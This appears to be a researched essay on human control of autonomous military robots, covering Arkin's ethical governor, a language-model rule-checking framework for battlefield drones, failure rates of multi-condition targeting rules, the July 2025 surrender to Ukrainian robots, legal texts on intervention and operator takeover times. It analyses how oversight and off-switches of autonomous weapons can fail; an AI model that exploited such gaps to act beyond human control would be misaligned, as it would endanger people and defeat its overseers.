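Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the best-known early attempt to put such rules into software. In the late 2000s, he and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and checks every action that could kill.

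The governor stores each rule as a record with a plain-language description, its origin and a logical formula. Under one formula, the governor prohibits the attack if "the target has been identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark" are both true. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, while the rules for one mission go into a short-term memory, similar to the division between design limits and mission settings.

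The governor checks a proposed attack in four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
3. It blocks the attack unless a mission rule requires the robot to engage this kind of target.
4. It looks for the weapon and release point that would do the least damage to civilians and buildings, and blocks the attack if the damage would still be too great for the target's importance.

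The third step is stricter than ordinary rules of engagement, which mostly permit force rather than require it. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot should attack only what people have explicitly told it to attack, not everything it is permitted to attack. This keeps the list of targets short, but a robot obliged to attack will fire unless a person stops it, while a soldier who only has permission can choose not to.

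Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on an event the press reported in 2006, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral inside its permitted zone. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The team assumed that a robot would one day be able to identify targets accurately, so the demonstration tested the governor's logic but not whether a robot could recognize real people and places.

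### The responsibility advisor

A second program, the "responsibility advisor", was meant to make people accept responsibility before a mission. When the operator logs in, the program checks their authorisation and date of training. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has approved. The program presents the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases, and the operator has to acknowledge each. It then presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

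The advisor also handles overrides. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must authorise an override to make the robot fire when the governor has blocked it. The system also notifies military lawyers and international authorities of such an override. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against overriding the governor to allow firing and suggest that designers might leave this option out, so that people could only make the robot more restrained.

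The proposed override logic has a dangerous weakness if designers apply it literally. An override reverses whatever the governor has set. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck and the operator overrides it to stop the shot. A moment later the truck passes a hospital, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it reverses that decision too and permits the shot. A safe design needs a separate stop control that can only block a shot.

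The team only partly implemented the advisor. In a feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios. The test did not show whether real operators would read them or make better decisions. An operator who has clicked through the same screens many times may accept them without thinking.

It is unclear whether any army ever used either program. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he got little or no feedback after handing in such projects and did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the architecture.

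### Later proposals

Researchers have kept developing the idea, mostly outside the armed forces. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces it from Arkin's governor to "consequence engines", which simulate the results of possible actions and filter out the harmful ones, and to mathematical methods for verifying that such programs follow their rules. It also proposes a running total of how far a machine's behaviour has drifted from what is acceptable, because a governor that judges one action at a time can miss a pattern. The bridge robot might follow its rules each time it sounds the siren at a farmer, but its commander would not want it to do so forty times in a night. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies a related method to a robot arm, combining a continuous estimate of risk with a check against fixed rules.

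Language models offer another approach because they can take rules in ordinary language. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated military checkpoint with drones and ground robots. When a command arrives, a program searches a database for the three most relevant rules and gives them to a language model, along with the robots' current positions and battery levels. The model proposes a response, and a second step checks it against the rules. For example, the model should refuse an order to send every robot to the east gate if a rule requires at least one robot at each gate at all times.

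The best of the four models tested succeeded in all the test scenarios and took 4.17 seconds on average. A car at 36 kilometres an hour covers about 42 metres in that time. The method also has two weaknesses that success in a few scenarios does not rule out. The search ranks rules partly by the words they share with the command, so a vital rule with different wording could rank fourth and never reach the model. The second step uses the same language model with different instructions, so it may repeat a mistake made in the first step.

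Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want to turn mission plans and rules of engagement into legal documents that software enforces at the moment of each act. Some kinds of engagement would need approval from several officers. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They also list drafting among the limits of their approach, which would still need someone to choose the words and numbers.

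### Five conditions at a closed zone

Suppose a robot guards a closed zone and may act against an object only if five conditions all hold. The object must be inside the zone, during closed hours, and belong to a listed class. It must have kept moving after a warning, and no bystander may be close enough to come to harm. If the software judges each condition correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of one another, it judges all five correctly only about 77 percent of the time:

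0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.774

The robot attacks only when all five conditions appear to be met, so a single error often just stops it from attacking, and the other 23 percent of cases are not all wrongful attacks.

| Real situation | Robot acts | Robot holds back |
|---|---|---|
| All five conditions hold | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Four hold and one does not | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Three hold and two do not | 0.2% | 99.8% |

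Adding conditions makes the robot less likely to act against people it should leave alone, but more likely to miss real intruders. Even a 4.1 percent chance of acting wrongly can be too high if most visitors are harmless. Suppose 1,000 objects approach in a month, and all five conditions hold for only 10 of them. For each of the other 990, one condition does not hold, perhaps because a bystander is near. The robot would act correctly about 8 times and wrongly about 40 times, so more than four-fifths of its actions would be mistakes.

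To judge all five conditions correctly 95 percent of the time, the software would need to be right about 99 percent of the time on each. In practice, the clock would nearly always be right, but the judgement about bystanders would be right much less often.

The 0.2 percent in the last row is the risk of two errors coinciding, assuming they are independent. If fog makes the camera both miss a child and mistake a family car for a military truck, the risk could rise to about 4 percent.

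### Proportionality

Proportionality has no right answer that a sensor could find, though the calculation assumes that every condition does. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but it sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

Armies sometimes set a numerical limit on expected civilian casualties. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War (2025)*, a test of language models on the law of targeting, draws on one such limit from US doctrine, the non-combatant casualty value. A strike likely to exceed it needs approval from higher up. Software can check this limit easily, but staying below it does not make a strike proportionate, because two civilian deaths might be excessive if the target is an empty truck but not if it is a missile launcher.

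Arkin's prototype tried to weigh the importance of a target, rated from 1 to 5, against expected civilian harm, rated from none to high, using a table of permitted combinations. In one simulation, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The prototype found a point for releasing a bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack. Arkin's team described the values in the table as purely hypothetical. In a real system, an officer would have to decide beforehand how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a convoy, without knowing the specific target. The acceptable number could also change during the mission, for instance if the convoy turned out to be retreating.

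### Hostile intent

Rules of engagement often let soldiers use force against someone who shows hostile intent, before that person has attacked. A sensor can detect a rifle or a fast approach, but these are only signs of hostile intent. A person running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from shelling.

The French committee gives the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. It notes that even soldiers do not always resolve this the same way, because the decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and many weak signals. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence (2024)* raises a related objection to Arkin's governor. The software has to classify a situation correctly before it can apply a rule, even when soldiers are unarmed or civilians are taking part in the fighting.

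Solanki and colleagues included a rule that when intent is unclear, the robots should only monitor, which is a sensible default. They also included a rule that sensors must confirm hostile intent, but someone still has to do the difficult work of deciding what counts as confirmation.

Arkin offers a better way to reduce the problem. A soldier may shoot early out of fear of being killed, but a robot has no need to defend itself and can wait. Its settings could require an actual attack, rather than signs of one, before it fires. This works well when only the robot is at risk, but if it is protecting soldiers or a hospital, people may die while it waits.

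### The surrender of July 2025

A person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender is no longer a lawful target, unless they keep fighting or try to escape. A robot's settings therefore need to make it stop an attack when someone surrenders.

In July 2025 Russian soldiers surrendered to robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. According to the brigade's post, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026), small aerial drones and ground robots with explosives attacked the Russian fortifications. Another robot was approaching a destroyed dugout when the soldiers inside announced their surrender to avoid being blown up. Aerial drones then led the survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner. The brigade reported no losses and used no infantry in the attack.

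People were operating these robots remotely, so an operator could understand the surrender and hold back the explosion. If the same robot had been in autonomous mode, with orders to drive to the dugout and explode, the place, time and type of target would still have matched its settings after the soldiers gave up. It could have been stopped only by a condition that called off the attack if they surrendered.

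A condition that makes the robot stop attacking when people surrender would be difficult to write. People surrender by raising their hands, waving cloth, shouting or throwing down weapons, and some are too badly wounded to do any of these. Software that accepts only one signal will miss the others, but if it stops for anything white, the enemy can halt an attack by hanging out a sheet. Soldiers face false surrenders too, but they can shout an instruction and see whether the other person obeys.

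After a robot stops attacking people who surrender, someone still has to take them prisoner. Arkin's governor had a step for this, in which the robot would call friendly forces. In the July attack there were no infantry on the spot, so the drone crews had to guide the prisoners across the battlefield. A commander who sends only robots therefore needs to plan how people can surrender to them and where the prisoners should go.

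### Leaving the judgements to people

Supporters of autonomous mode can reply that a robot does not have to make any of these judgements. A commander can choose settings so narrow that people have already made the judgements or will make them during the mission. If a minefield surrounds the closed zone and the civilians have left, there is little need to check for bystanders. At sea, a robot might have permission to act only against incoming missiles, so it would not have to judge whether a target was surrendering.

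NATO's targeting process follows a similar principle. In *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, the Dutch marine officer and legal scholar Mark Roorda describes how people make the necessary legal, ethical and operational decisions at each stage before a system goes into action. They can consider proportionality for a known target at a known time instead of writing a general formula for all targets.

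The settings can also make the robot refer difficult cases to a person. The French committee's questions for the legal review of a new weapon include what the system must do when it is uncertain about a target or harm to civilians, and when it must report to soldiers. In the example of the closed zone, the robot could ask for approval before every action. If the operator recognised nine in ten of its mistaken proposals, the 40 wrongful actions a month would fall to 4. This is only possible if the operator has time to check each proposal and doesn't simply trust the machine.

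Arkin compares robots in battle with human soldiers, who also make mistakes and sometimes commit crimes. He does not expect the robots to be perfectly ethical. That is a fair standard for a robot's overall record, but people still need a way to stop an attack that everyone can see is wrong.

The reply is convincing for supply robots, whose settings mostly cover routes, times and speed, and for weapons with a very limited class of targets. It is weaker for attacks on places where people are present, because a judgement made beforehand can become outdated. The Russian soldiers were lawful targets when the attack began, but not after they surrendered. Shorter time windows and requiring approval just before the explosion both reduce this risk, but approval is useful only if the operator can still see the dugout and reach the robot in time.

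## What taking back control means and which rules require it

Suppose the explosive robot heading for the dugout in July 2025 had been in autonomous mode when the Russian soldiers surrendered. Its operator could have refused to approve the explosion, halted the robot, cancelled the attack, sent the robot somewhere else, driven it away manually or disabled it. A soldier might call any of these "taking back control", but they require different knowledge and equipment, and they leave the robot and its explosives in different states.

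### Six ways to intervene

| Act | What the human must know | What must work | State of the robot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing approval | What the robot proposes to attack, and why that would be wrong | Software that asks and then waits for an answer | In autonomous mode, perhaps ready to ask again |
| Halting the robot | That something is wrong, and that the robot can safely stop where it is | A stop command and the brakes | Standing still, switched on and perhaps still armed |
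| Cancelling an engagement | Which attack is under way, and whether there is still time to stop it | A command that reaches the weapon or its fuse | In autonomous mode, free to attack other targets |
| Changing the mission | Where the robot is, how much battery it has and what it should do instead | A link that carries new settings and confirms them | In autonomous mode, with new limits |
| Steering by hand | The robot's position, speed, surroundings and faults | Live video, quick response and software that gives up the controls | Under remote control, and dependent on the link |
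| Disabling the machine | What it is carrying, who is nearby and whether the unit can do without it | A shut-off that works even if the main software has failed | Out of action, perhaps for good, wherever it happens to be |

Refusing approval is the easiest act to make reliable, because the robot will not proceed without a command, even if the link fails. But this works only if someone has set the robot to request approval, and strictly speaking it is not a way of taking back control.

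Halting requires the least knowledge, so it suits an operator who can see that something is wrong but not what. However, stopping a robot's tracks does not necessarily stop its weapon. A robot parked beside the dugout with a timer running on its explosives is as dangerous as before, and a gun robot may keep firing if separate programs control its driving and its gun. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot halt, so the closest it can come is to circle.

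An operator can cancel an engagement by a gun only until it fires, but can cancel one by the robot at the dugout right up to the explosion. The software also has to keep the cancellation in effect. Otherwise, the robot may select the dugout again a minute later if it still matches the robot's description of a target.

A commander can change the mission even when the robot is working properly, for example because a new order has arrived. The danger is that the robot receives the new destination but keeps the old list of targets, so it should confirm the complete set of new settings before acting on any of them. Under the French committee's guidelines, only the chain of command may change a mission's targets or cancel it, so the operator may also need an order before doing either.

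Steering by hand demands the most from the operator, who needs time to understand a situation the robot has been handling alone. It also makes the robot depend on its communications link, which it may not have needed in autonomous mode. If the link is poor, taking the controls can make the robot less safe.

How safe it is to disable a robot depends on how its designers built the shut-off. Some weapons have a self-destruct mechanism, but if the robot at the dugout destroyed itself, the effect would be much the same as that of the attack. Its operator would need a way to make the explosives safe, and someone would still have to collect them. A disabled vehicle can also block a narrow track or be captured by the enemy.

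Taking back control often requires more than one act. At the dugout, the operator would probably want to cancel the attack, then halt the robot, then drive it back by hand. An operator told to "take control if necessary" has to work out that order under pressure.

### When halting is more dangerous than continuing

Suppose a robot is carrying a wounded soldier across 100 metres of open ground at 5 kilometres an hour. After 40 metres, the operator sees a warning that one of its cameras has failed. If the robot continues, it will reach the trees in about 43 seconds. If the operator halts it, takes two minutes to find the fault and take over the steering, and then drives on at the same speed, the soldier will spend about another 2 minutes 43 seconds in the open.

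Suppose also that enemy drones have a 10 percent chance of hitting the robot in each minute it is exposed. The chance of a hit is about 7 percent if the robot continues and 25 percent if it halts. With these invented figures, halting is safer only if continuing with the broken camera carries more than about a 19 percent chance of an equally serious accident before the robot reaches the trees. The risk could be that high if the robot has lost its only forward camera and there is a ravine ahead, but that is unlikely if it has lost one camera of four and is on a flat track.

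The planner can make this choice easier by marking safe stopping places along the route. The operator could then have two commands, "stop now" and "stop at the next safe place". If the robot can no longer determine its position, it cannot carry out "stop at the next safe place", so the operator still needs "stop now".

### The texts compared

The rules on intervention differ in legal force. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, binds the states that have joined it. The United States has not joined. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to the department and its forces. Britain and NATO have published policies on military AI, and France has set out its position in UN talks.

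The other two texts are drafts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises rules that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026. The other draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which has been working on elements of a possible agreement. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its *Rolling text* contains the wording on which it had provisionally agreed by 18 December 2025.

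| Text | Operative words | Does it require a power to intervene during the mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57(2)(b) | An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful on listed grounds | It requires people to stop the attack if they can, but does not expressly require weapons that they can stop |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | Yes, for AI that shows unintended behaviour |
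| US Senate committee draft | "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Yes, including manual control |
| British policy, 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | No, limits set beforehand can be enough |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "disengagement or deactivation of systems" | Yes, for AI that shows unintended behaviour |
| French position at the UN | A ban on weapons "completely outside human control" | No, if commanders control the weapon's effects in other ways |
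| UN expert group draft, December 2025 | "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" able to self-destruct or deactivate itself | No, an automatic mechanism can be enough |

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate. Another article of the protocol protects people who surrender.

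The words "becomes apparent" refer to what people learn after they have decided to attack, so a careful decision beforehand does not fulfil the duty on its own. It is less clear whether a duty to stop an attack also implies a duty to use weapons that people can stop.

Armies have always used weapons that they cannot call back, such as artillery shells, and firing them is not unlawful for that reason. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty applies only to those with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, words the equivalent rule of customary law as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. By that standard, an operator who has lost all contact with a robot does not break the rule by failing to stop it.

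An army may not be able to avoid this duty by buying weapons that nobody can stop, because Article 57 also obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons and methods. A commander who sends a robot without a working link, when one with a link was available and would have done the job, may therefore have broken the law before the robot sets off.

The comparison with a shell also becomes weaker the longer a robot operates. Little can change during a shell's short flight, but a robot that searches an area for six hours may still be looking for targets after a family has returned to its home there. The most convincing reading of Article 57 is therefore that the power to intervene matters more as the mission gets longer and the area gets larger, but is not compulsory for every weapon at every moment.

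The British delegation stressed the earlier stages when the UN expert group met in September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, the delegate said that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, and that "measures of control" then put these judgements into practice. This describes the planning of an attack well but is less informative about paragraph 2(b), which matters when the expectations turn out to be wrong.

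Article 57(2)(b) applies only to attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. The US directive likewise excludes unarmed vehicles and aircraft. Neither covers an unarmed robot on a supply run or an evacuation. Whether anyone can take back control of those robots depends mainly on what the army buys and its procedures.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase does not mention control, and a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. Other provisions cover what happens after the weapon is switched on.

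The interface must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. It must also provide feedback on the system's status, which operators need in order to judge when to intervene. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else end the engagement or request further input from the operator. This last rule does not require human action, since a timer that ends the attack would satisfy it.

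The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI must be "governable". This includes the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not specify that a human must do this, but together with the rule on interfaces, it requires designers to give operators some way to switch functions off.

Operators cannot take back control of every weapon at every moment. The directive treats some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous weapons if procedures make it likely that they will find only the targets an operator selected. It allows these missiles even though operators usually cannot call them back after launch.

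An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon is defined as one that lets operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. The directive does not require all autonomous weapons to be supervised, but it makes supervised weapons easier to approve for certain defensive tasks. For example, a supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles does not need the special review that applies to most other autonomous weapons. In that review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before development and again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

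De Boisboissel's demand for control "at any time" goes further than the "governable" principle, which covers only unintended behaviour. The directive is closer to his demand that leaders include robots in their planning, since it requires senior commanders to integrate autonomous weapons into mission planning "as appropriate".

### The ordered revision

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it orders the Secretary of War, who heads the Defense Department, to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons. The fact sheet gives no deadline. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 directive is the best available guide to US policy.

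The memorandum gives some indication of the likely direction. It requires departments to ensure that the AI systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", and that nobody, including a company, can without prior approval disable, degrade or modify a system that US forces depend on.

This affects who may hold the power to disable a robot. If a manufacturer kept for itself the remote shut-off that De Boisboissel wants, it could stop an army's robots during a battle, so the US government wants to decide who has that ability. An approval process needs care, though, because if a fault makes a whole fleet of robots dangerous, the company's engineers may notice before any commander does.

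In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions. Even a small change could affect the power to intervene, because the easier route to approval depends on whether a weapon counts as operator-supervised.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Arms Control Association notes has lacked a clear definition, and adds more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems. The systems would need methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. They would also have to give the people controlling them enough monitoring data and record how they select targets.

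These requirements cover more of the six acts than those in any of the other texts. They also reflect the fact that a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot see what the robot is doing. But designers might struggle to apply them to every weapon. For example, a person could not steer an interceptor missile by hand in the few seconds before it hits its target. The rule on manual control would have to allow exceptions, or apply to the launcher rather than to each missile.

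The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law and set up a record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record could show how often operators have to intervene and whether they succeed. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

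The committee is open to autonomous weapons. It urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose tasks would include developing doctrine. The Pentagon has its own plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Vincent (2026) reported on in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

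The committee has approved the draft, but to become law it must pass both houses of Congress in the same form and then go to the president. It is unclear whether the provisions on intervention have survived that process.

### British, NATO and French positions

Britain's defence ministry, in a 2022 policy on AI in defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean that a person supervises the weapon in real time, or that people control it through the limits they set for the system. The policy therefore allows a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, if those limits suit the circumstances.

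The British delegate defended a similar view at the UN in September 2026, arguing that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet" of the controls needed to comply with the law. A limit on the area in which a robot may fire is also a form of control. It works without a link or an operator's attention, but it does not adapt to circumstances that the people who set it did not foresee.

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI are closer to the US directive. Under the principle of "governability", AI applications must allow people to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles are a political commitment and do not set a time limit for deactivation to take effect.

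A British armed robot could meet both British policy and NATO's principles even though its operator might not be able to remove an individual target from its list. British policy allows the commander to make all the judgements about targets beforehand, and NATO's principles require that the operator have an off switch for malfunctions.

France has argued at the UN for banning lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and for regulating other weapons with autonomous functions. At the September meeting, the ICRC's delegate named France among the states that do not think the law of armed conflict necessarily requires direct human control over the weapon itself. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. A commander might do this by sending a robot only into a minefield that civilians cannot enter.

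Judgement exercised beforehand can therefore satisfy the French position at the UN. The French ethics committee recommends an employment framework that goes further, requiring that the chain of command be able to change or cancel a mission in progress.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The UN expert group's December 2025 draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons comply with international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take, including operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command and limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

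The draft also asks states to ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a state could choose a weapon that switches itself off after an hour and that nobody can stop before then. The timer limits how long a mistake can last, but it would not protect a person who surrenders after ten minutes.

In September 2026 the delegates disagreed about how much human control the text should require during an operation. One proposed edit would have required humans to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the notion of autonomy, and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully.

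This is a good objection to requiring that someone be able to stop every shot, but it is less convincing when applied to an air-defence system as a whole. A crew that has no time to stop the first missile may still be able to switch the system off before it fires a second one at the wrong aircraft. Being able to intervene is also less demanding than intervening all the time.

Israel's delegate wanted to avoid the phrase "human judgment and control" because readers might read it as ongoing control over the system. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the system's design, its operational limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Canada's delegate said that people could act before or during an attack, depending on the context, and that the listed measures were not cumulative obligations.

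The ICRC's delegate insisted that the measures were a minimum, not optional. The delegate pointed out that some of the measures use the word "can", so they require only that a user is able to do something. For example, a duty to have an off switch does not require anyone to press it. Bangladesh's delegate also worried that weak wording could turn essential safeguards into options.

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, says states should retain four parts of the draft: oversight by a responsible chain of command, operational limits, the assurance that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

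Another way to protect people is to choose targets that make intervention less necessary. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because of the risk to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object during a mission, so the weapon's operator has fewer changes to watch for.

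### The UN report and the review conference

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By the final day, the wording had become "control and human judgment", the order that Israel and Britain preferred. According to that day's United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that this wording should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the text created no new legal obligations.

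The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The group's chair explained that the characterisation depends on what the system can do. A weapon with a stop button therefore still fits it if the weapon can attack without human help.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition can cover a loose network of machines. One sensor finds a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and another machine attacks, and these roles may change during the mission. An operator who halts one robot may not stop the attack, because another machine can take over its part. Taking back control therefore requires a command that cancels the engagement throughout the network.

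In November the convention's member states met in Geneva for its Seventh Review Conference, where many hoped to start negotiating a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in which 98 states supported or were open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the negotiations.

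*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker during the final night. At around two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

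The expert group now has a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

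## Noticing a failure and taking over in time

An off switch protects people only if somebody uses it before the harm happens. Suppose a supply robot is driving autonomously along a track at 15 kilometres an hour, and rain has washed part of the track away. The software mistakes the gap for a shadow, so the robot drives on. An operator can prevent the accident only if the mistake is visible on the screen. The operator then has to notice it, understand it, decide to step in and press a key, and the robot has to receive the command and brake.

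### The time budget

The operator has real control only if all these steps together take less time than the robot needs to reach the gap:

time to show + notice + understand + decide + act + respond < time to harm

With invented but plausible figures, a takeover might look like this:

| Step | At the washed-out track | Time | Distance at 15 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure shows | The gap appears in the video, and the robot does not slow down | 2 s | 8 m |
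| The operator notices | The operator looks up from another screen | 3 s | 13 m |
| The operator understands | "That is a hole, and the robot has not seen it" | 2 s | 8 m |
| The operator decides | Halt, or steer around it? | 1 s | 4 m |
| The operator acts | The operator finds and presses the halt key | 1 s | 4 m |
| The robot responds | The command arrives and the brakes take hold | 1 s | 4 m |
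| Total | | 10 s | about 42 m |

If the failure begins 60 metres from the gap, the operator has 14.4 seconds, which is enough to stop the robot. If it begins 30 metres away, the operator has 7.2 seconds, and the robot falls in just after the operator understands what is wrong.

A planner can use the same calculation to set a speed limit. If the camera shows holes from 30 metres away and a takeover takes ten seconds, the robot must drive at less than 3 metres a second, or about 11 kilometres an hour. But a slower robot spends longer in view of enemy drones.

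The rules on who may intervene can also delay a takeover. If the operator has to radio the commander for permission and the call takes 20 seconds, the robot covers another 83 metres. To prevent accidents of this kind, operators therefore need the authority to halt the robot without asking first.

### Takeover times in cars

The best measurements come from research on self-driving cars, where the driver has to take over when the software reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after an alarm went off or a hazard appeared.

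Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a one-minute countdown, so it probably shows how long people take when they are not rushed. In experiments that compared a short time limit with a long one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with the long limit.

Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who were not. Watching or reading something without holding it added only about 0.3 seconds. A robot operator typing a message on a tablet when something goes wrong is in a similar position to the drivers holding a device.

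These times end when the driver first acts, well before the car is safe. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and compared how long drivers took to act with how long researchers recommended giving them. In the ten studies that allowed the comparison, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended limits left them another 6 seconds. Drivers therefore had more than two-thirds of the recommended time left when they began to act, but they still had to steer around the obstacle and steady the car.

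Liang and colleagues report that the 7 seconds many experiments give drivers to take over may be too short for them to understand the situation. But if a warning comes very early, drivers may see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. The review recommends predicting how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and adding a safety margin.

An average is a poor basis for that margin because most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few respond very slowly, and the slow ones have the accidents. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) acknowledges this limit of the 129-study analysis and adds that it measured how fast people took over, but not how well.

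Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. A robot's operator may have been watching an uneventful drive for hours. The operator also sees the ground through a camera and cannot feel the vehicle tilt, so the takeover times measured for cars probably underestimate how long a military robot's operator would need. A low speed helps the operator, because a robot at 15 kilometres an hour covers only 29 metres in 7 seconds, while a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers 233 metres.

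### How an operator can tell that a robot is unreliable

A unit should gather some of the evidence about a robot's reliability before the mission. A robot that fails on 3 percent of runs still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 test runs without a failure, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent with the same confidence, the unit would need about 300 runs without a failure. The result holds only for the kind of ground and weather in which the unit tested.

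*Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (National Research Council, 2005) summarises a 2004 workshop at which the psychologist Christopher Wickens advised against automating any function less than 70 to 80 percent reliable, because doing so would make performance worse. This is a threshold for whether automation helps at all. A robot that recognises four out of five holes might reduce an operator's work, but it should not be left unsupervised on a track with holes.

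During the mission, a robot can check itself for faults by comparing measurements that should agree. If the wheels have turned far enough to cover 50 metres but the satellite receiver registers only 10, either the wheels are slipping or someone is jamming the receiver. The robot can then slow down and call the operator.

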